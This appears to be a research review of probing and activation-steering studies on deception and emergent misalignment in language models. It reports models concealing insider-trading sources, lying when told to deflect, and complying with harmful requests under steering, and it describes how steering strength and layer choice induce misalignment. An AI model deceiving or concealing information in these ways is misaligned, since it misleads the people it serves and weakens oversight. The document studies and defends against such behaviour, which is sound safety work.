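Suppose someone tells a model to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Some questions later, they ask which option it chose. Every run of the game has the same text up to that question, so the model is in the same state each time. If it says 7 in one run and 3 in another, the difference can only have arisen when it picked the words of its final answer. The answer therefore doesn't show that the model had chosen a number earlier.

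Shkolnikov ran this game on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and their answers were spread across the ten options. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models assigned that option about 99.9% of the probability, so they can evidently keep a secret choice when there is one. Once a model had named an option in the conversation, it stuck with that option about 99% of the time and gave reasons for having chosen it.

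The argument applies to activations as well as words. A probe that reads a model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?" measures the model's state after the question, which may have changed that state. Such a probe can still help catch lies after the fact, because the earlier lie is still in the conversation and the model may well represent it as false. But the probe can't establish that the model had planned the lie.

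The argument also allows that a model's answer may sometimes be settled in advance. If a model would answer "7" in 99 out of 100 runs, its earlier state almost determined the answer. Merrill and Srivastava's method can detect this because it samples forwards from a fixed point instead of asking the model about its earlier state.

### What a valid test requires

To test whether activations predict an action, researchers must measure them before the model's reasoning reveals what it will do, and the reasoning often reveals this early. In Shkolnikov's experiment on concealing insider trading, the models had already stated their eventual answer in about 87% of the traces by the time of the measurement. Cutting each trace before the first sentence that committed to an answer solved this problem, as did the cuts Yuan and colleagues made.

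The test also has to distinguish signs of the coming action from signs of the situation. The cleanest way is to compare traces that start from the same prompt but end differently, as Merrill and Srivastava do. Otherwise, researchers need to show that the probe beats a baseline that uses only the prompt or its subject, and that it still works on new subjects with a threshold they set beforehand.

One sampled answer per prompt is not enough, because it can misrepresent the model's state. Shkolnikov asked models factual questions about an equipment log and found cases where the model preferred the true answer but random sampling could still produce the false one, as it did for about one answer in five. Sampling many endings, as Merrill and Srivastava do, gives a probability for a probe to predict.

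It also shows the best a probe could do. Suppose half of the prompts lead to deception 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A perfect probe would identify which half each prompt belonged to. It would then score a random deceptive case above a random honest one with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the two would tie with a probability of 0.32. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.80, and no probe that reads only the state after the prompt could do better. Fomin and colleagues' 0.801 could therefore be mediocre or close to the best possible, depending on how much chance affected their models' continuations.

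Labelling the examples becomes the main difficulty when the claim is about deceptive intent rather than deceptive behaviour. Smith and colleagues point out that a model may deceive by reflex, as an opossum plays dead, or because the prompt reads like fiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the prompts from the MASK honesty benchmark. A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, it maintained that identity so firmly that they think it may not have been lying. Labelling from the model's written reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because any deception the model doesn't write down would be labelled honest.

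Smith and colleagues recommend changing the circumstances and checking whether the behaviour changes too. Shkolnikov did this in the insider-trading scenario by varying whether the manager already knew where the tip came from. When the manager didn't know and could still be fooled, the preference for concealing the source was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded, but the results are evidence that the chance to mislead someone influenced the answer, which labelling the finished answer can't show.

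Merrill and Srivastava's collection, which they have released, comes closest to what such a test needs. The obvious next step would be to train a linear probe on the activations just before each juncture and check whether it can estimate the deception rate there in an environment left out of its training data. The probe should have to outperform a language model that reads the same text.

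## What does steering show about where and when misalignment can be changed?

Steering changes misaligned behaviour most when it is applied at moderate strength, in layers between about a third and halfway through the model, and to the prompt as well as the answer. Suppressing a direction during training can prevent most emergent misalignment, but some methods also stop the model from learning its intended task. These results are much weaker evidence about how a model misbehaves without steering, partly because the shifts that work are often far larger than any that occur naturally.

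### How hard to push

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on the insecure code from Betley and colleagues. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests and averaged the difference in their activations to get one vector per layer. They added multiples of these vectors to the original model's activations and gave it the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. An answer counted as misaligned if it was harmful and coherent.

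When the first 16 of the model's 64 layers were steered, the share of misaligned answers was 0.3% at a steering strength (α) of 1, 8.6% at 2, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and 0% at 5. The share fell above 2.5 because most answers became incoherent, not because the model became safer. At α = 3, only 63 of the 313 answers were coherent, and 40 of those were harmful. At α = 5, only four were coherent. The useful range is narrow, since moving from 2 to 2.5 more than quadrupled the share.

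*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found a similar pattern across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from deception and manipulation to talking like a pirate. For most of them, the trait became more pronounced and then less so as steering strength increased, while coherence fell throughout. Misaligned traits peaked at a lower level than simple personas and faded sooner. Steering produced misaligned traits about as well as a prompt did, but the steered answers often strayed from the question. Across all behaviours, their relevance averaged 44 out of 100, compared with about 80 for prompting.

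Cao and colleagues' results may reflect refusal more than malice, because StrongREJECT tests whether a model complies with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues' controls showed that a model can comply with such requests without becoming broadly malicious. Refusal is also easy to disrupt, and Cao and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2025) in which even random vectors weakened it.

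### Which layers to steer

The idea that steering works best fairly early in a model predates the research on emergent misalignment. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan et al., 2024) used directions for traits such as selfishness and altruism to change how Llama 2 13B Chat represented its user. It tested every other layer from 5 to 39, and steering at layer 13 had the largest effect. Subtracting the "selfish user" direction there raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 39% to about 52%.

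Their explanation is that the early layers are still processing the meaning of the input and the late layers mostly determine the next word. Consistent with this, the directions for refusing and for complying were very similar in the early layers, differed most around layer 15 and then became more similar again.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, searched for the best layer at which to steer two newer models toward honesty. The table compares their results with the best of the four groups of layers that Cao and colleagues tried.

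| Study | Model | Best layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat | 13 of 40 | 33% |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | 22–25 of 64 | 34–39% |
| Herbster and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 26 of 80 | 33% |
| Herbster and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 32 of 64 | 50% |

The agreement is fairly good, but the best depth evidently varies between models, so a developer would have to find it again for each new one.

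Cao and colleagues' comparison of layers gives limited support to their conclusion that steering higher layers does not cause misalignment. At α = 3, steering layers 22–25 made 33.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 14.4% for layers 21–24 and 10.2% for layers 19–23. The conclusion rests on layers 24 and 25, which made only 0.3% of answers misaligned when steered without the others. But these two layers are part of the most effective range, and they are less than 40% of the way through the model.

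A likelier explanation is that the steering was too weak. Vectors added at each layer accumulate in the residual stream, so steering two layers adds up to about half as much as steering four. In the strength experiment, reducing the steering strength by a fifth removed most of the effect. A fair comparison would hold the total steering strength constant. The smaller differences may also be noise, because what appears to be the same setting, layers 22–25 at α = 3, gave a different result (23.3%) in the main experiment.

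There is better evidence that the last layers are a poor place to intervene. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's training penalty was much less effective at the final layer than at layer 20 of 32.

The best layer for a probe may not be the best one for steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B contained information about five kinds of factual concept in a nonlinear form, but that steering there with the mean difference had no effect.

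### One direction or ten?

Cao and colleagues also tested how many dimensions are needed to produce the effect. They took the activation differences for individual prompts, found the directions along which these varied most, and combined the top ones into a steering vector of the usual length. With one direction, no answers were misaligned. The misalignment rate rose to 7.0% with three directions and 13.4% with ten, and stayed at about 13% with fifteen. They conclude that the harmful part of the vector lies mainly in a small number of dimensions.

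The method subtracts the average difference before it looks for directions, so the experiment doesn't show that misalignment needs ten dimensions. Suppose that fine-tuning shifts every activation by (2, 0, 1), plus a small amount in the second entry that differs between prompts. After the subtraction, the leading direction is (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to the average shift. It is therefore not surprising that the first direction failed. The ordinary mean difference, also a single direction at each layer, did better than any of the combinations, with 23% to 34% misaligned answers.

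Whether one vector is enough probably depends on how consistent the differences between paired examples are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the differences between individual pairs point in roughly the same direction as their average. When their directions vary widely, adding the average to every activation poorly approximates the change that any one activation needs. Bas and Novak, however, found almost no correlation (−0.05) between steering success and the distance between the two groups of examples.

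### Which tokens to steer

In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues steered the prompt and the first three tokens of the answer, without comparing other choices. Herbster and colleagues did compare them, using a model that had reason to lie. They told Llama 3.3 70B that it had made a particular mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and instructed it either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect. A linear probe trained on the two kinds of response gave them an honesty direction. They then told the model to deflect in 112 new scenarios and steered it towards honesty in three ways:

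- **Fixed:** add the same vector to every token.
- **Target:** move a token to a set position along the direction, but only if it falls below the probe's threshold.
- **Mirror:** move a token across the threshold, by an amount proportional to how far below it lies.

If p is a token's position along the direction and m is the threshold, the two selective methods change p only when p < m:

target: p′ = μ + ασ

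mirror: p′ = p + 2α(m − p)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the positions of honest responses. With a threshold of 5 and α = 1, the mirror method moves a token at 3 to 7 and a token at 4.9 to 5.1, and leaves a token at 6 unchanged.

An AI judge rated the answers' honesty from 0 to 100. Without steering, the model scored 93 when told to be honest and 24 when told to deflect. The table gives its scores when told to deflect and steered:

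| Method | All tokens, including the prompt | Answer tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 75 | 38 |
| Target | 77 | 42 |
| Mirror | 62 | 42 |

Steering the prompt made a large difference, probably because it had already weakened the instruction to deflect before the answer began. The prompt also seems to matter in fine-tuned models, which have no such instruction to weaken. Ustaomeroglu and Qu took a model that had become misaligned despite their penalty and replaced its activations on the prompt tokens alone with the original model's. This reduced misalignment much more when done in the earlier layers than in the later ones.

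### How selective are the selective methods?

Steering only the tokens that a probe flags as dishonest should do less damage than steering every token, but only if the probe flags the right ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Llama scored 82.2% without steering. With honesty steering, it scored 78.9% under the mirror method, about 69% under the fixed method and 65.8% under the target method. The target method scored lowest because much ordinary text falls below Llama's honesty threshold, so the method steered the model on exam questions that had nothing to do with lying.

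The corrections are also very large. For honesty in Llama, Herbster and colleagues chose α = 4 for the mirror method, which would move the token in the example from 3 to 19. For the target method they chose α = 36, which puts a token 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the standard deviation is calculated from response averages and single tokens vary more, but it still does not return the token to a normal value.

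The selective methods caused less repetition in long conversations than the fixed method, and none of the three measurably slowed the model down.

### Why honesty recovered more than alignment

Herbster and colleagues then tested the selective methods on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, steered it with the honesty direction from the original model, and measured its honesty on the MASK benchmark.

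| Model | Misaligned answers | Honest answers on MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 56.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| Fine-tuned, target method | 24.2% | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned, mirror method | 20.8% | 74.6% |

Steering removed at most half of the misaligned answers but made the model much more honest than it had originally been. The most obvious explanation is that the direction represents honesty, and a model can be openly malicious. Steering towards honesty would then reduce malicious answers only to the extent that malicious and dishonest answers share internal representations.

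"Recovered" may also be the wrong word for the change in honesty, because the original model was not very honest on MASK to begin with. In a separate test, the same two methods raised the original model's score from 53.6% to 81.2% and 75.5%, almost exactly the scores the fine-tuned model reached after steering. Steering seems to bring honesty to about the same level whatever the starting point, rather than undo what fine-tuning changed.

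A direction closer to the cause of the misalignment might have reduced it further. In OpenAI's experiments on GPT-4o, restoring the assistant latent brought misalignment below 1%, although the model and the test were different. Steering the fine-tuned Llama with an unrelated direction of the same length would show how much of the improvement was specific to honesty.

Herbster and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not rotate the honesty direction, but their result shows only that the original direction still works. Testing for rotation would require recomputing the direction in the fine-tuned model and measuring its cosine similarity to the original.

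### Suppressing a direction while the model learns

Steering a finished model leaves the misaligned weights in place. Several methods try instead to stop training from producing them. In BLOCK-EM, which Ustaomeroglu and Qu used to penalise 20 latents, the loss of coherence depends on the penalty's weight, λ. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice made 40% of answers misaligned. BLOCK-EM reduced this to 21% at λ = 1,000 with almost no loss of coherence, and to 2.8% at λ = 100,000, but at that setting 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalised one left about 3% of answers misaligned and kept coherence near normal.

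The researchers found these latents using financial advice alone, but the same latents also worked for other kinds of harmful data. At the setting that reduced misalignment by 93% on average, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and success at the narrow task, giving bad advice, fell by about 4%. Nobody would normally want to preserve that ability, but it provides a difficult test of whether a method can prevent broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow task.

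Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), removes directions for unwanted concepts during training instead of penalising them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu group it with other methods that constrain a model's internal representations while it learns. Their own method differs by finding the latents automatically, so nobody has to name the concepts in advance. In Nadaf's experiment, ablation during training prevented misalignment but also kept the model from learning the narrow advice.

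Preventive steering does the opposite and adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) credits the method to Chen and colleagues (2025). Bad training data pushes the model in an "evil" direction. If the researcher has already moved the activations that way, training puts less pressure on the weights to produce the same shift. The researcher stops adding the vector once training ends.

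Kaczér and colleagues found that steering a model towards evil during ordinary fine-tuning prevented emergent misalignment very well while keeping answers coherent. But it also hindered the narrow task, and in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning at all. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, and one steered towards evil presumably makes few attempts worth rewarding.

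Kaczér and colleagues recommend mixing ordinary examples into the harmful training data, choosing those to which misaligned models assign much lower probability than an aligned model does. This method doesn't use directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that BLOCK-EM had a better trade-off than preventive steering, steering after training and two other defences, but they did not compare it with this kind of data selection.

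These methods show that blocking certain directions from the start of training changes what a model learns, at least for a while. With BLOCK-EM, misalignment returned when training continued. All of the methods act throughout training, so the results don't show whether a particular stage matters most.

### Does the model normally use the direction?

When steering makes a model misbehave, it shows that adding enough of the direction changes the behaviour, but not that the model uses the direction when it misbehaves without steering.

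Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this distinction on harmless tasks. In one, they gave Llama ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. A scrambled version paired the same translations with the wrong words. A steering vector built from correct prompts made the model translate properly despite the scrambled examples. They wanted to know whether the vector recreated the state that a correct prompt produces.

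It did not, at least at the layer they steered. The table shows how much each change favoured the right answer. A score of 1 is the effect of replacing the last token's activation, at that layer and every later one, with the activation from the correct prompt. The Qwen task was to put verbs into the past tense.

| Change at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Add the full steering vector | 0.54 | 0.82 |
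| Add the vector at the size of the natural difference | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Substitute the real activation from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The full vector was 77 times as long as the natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, and they steered only at the last token. The models may well represent the task at other tokens or build it up over several layers. But the successful vector did something that a correct prompt does not do at the layer and token tested.

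Cao and colleagues' data suggest something similar for misalignment. At α = 1, they took the average shift that fine-tuning caused in the activations and added it to each of the first 16 layers. Because the additions accumulate, this should have moved the activations at least as far as fine-tuning had by the last of those layers. Yet only one of 313 answers (0.3%) was misaligned, compared with 19.8% for the fine-tuned model. The comparison is imperfect because the shift was averaged over coding requests, so it omits whatever fine-tuning changes on other prompts or during the answer.

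At α = 3, in layers chosen for each model, steering made the original models worse than the fine-tuned models that had supplied the vectors:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Fine-tuning hardly changed Llama's answers to these requests, but adding three times the resulting activation shift at each of three layers made a fifth of its answers harmful. The fine-tuned Llama almost never misbehaved on this test, so the vector can't be a record of its misbehavior there.

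Many different vectors can also have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. For small pushes, the change in a model's output is approximately Jv, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each entry of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

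so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Suppose later layers ignore the third entry of an activation. Steering with (2, 0, 1) and with (2, 0, −5) then changes the output equally, although the two vectors are almost at right angles. Behaviour alone cannot show which of them the model uses.

The experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They compared two ways of finding directions for five traits, including truthfulness and politeness, and found little difference in behaviour even when the directions were very different, with a cosine similarity of −0.54 in one case. If two vectors that point in largely opposite directions give the same result, perhaps neither had much effect.

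### What would be stronger evidence?

In a much harder test of an edit, Shih and colleagues also trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down its position after each one. They then changed the model's internal representation of one position without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the altered position in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. This shows that the edit altered something the model went on to use, rather than just making one answer more likely.

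Misalignment has no such exact rules, but a similar test is possible. If a direction represents an intention to deceive, adding it should make the model lie when a lie would serve its purpose, and the content of the lie should change with the incentive. If the direction only makes false or hostile text more likely, the model would produce such text regardless of the circumstances.

Short of that, a steering experiment needs several controls:

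- **Other directions of the same length.** These should include meaningful directions as well as random ones, as in the experiment by Fomin and colleagues. In Shih and colleagues' Qwen test, a vector built for a different task worked at least as well as the intended one, while a random direction was much weaker. Cao and colleagues used a vector from secure code, which produced no misaligned answers. But they did not scale it to match, so it may simply have been a smaller push.
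- **A push of natural size.** Researchers should measure how far the activations move when the model misbehaves without steering, and report the strength as a multiple of that distance.
- **Real activations.** Copying activations from a misaligned run into an aligned one shows whether the natural state at that point is enough to cause the behaviour.
- **Removal from a model that already misbehaves.** If the model depends on the direction, ablating it should reduce misalignment more than ablating random directions does.
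- **Coherence and ordinary ability.** A damaged model can appear safer because it no longer produces usable answers.

Ablating a direction comes closest to testing whether the model normally uses it, but the result can mislead. Ablation may reduce misbehaviour by disrupting something else, or it may fail to reduce it because the model can produce the same behaviour in another way.
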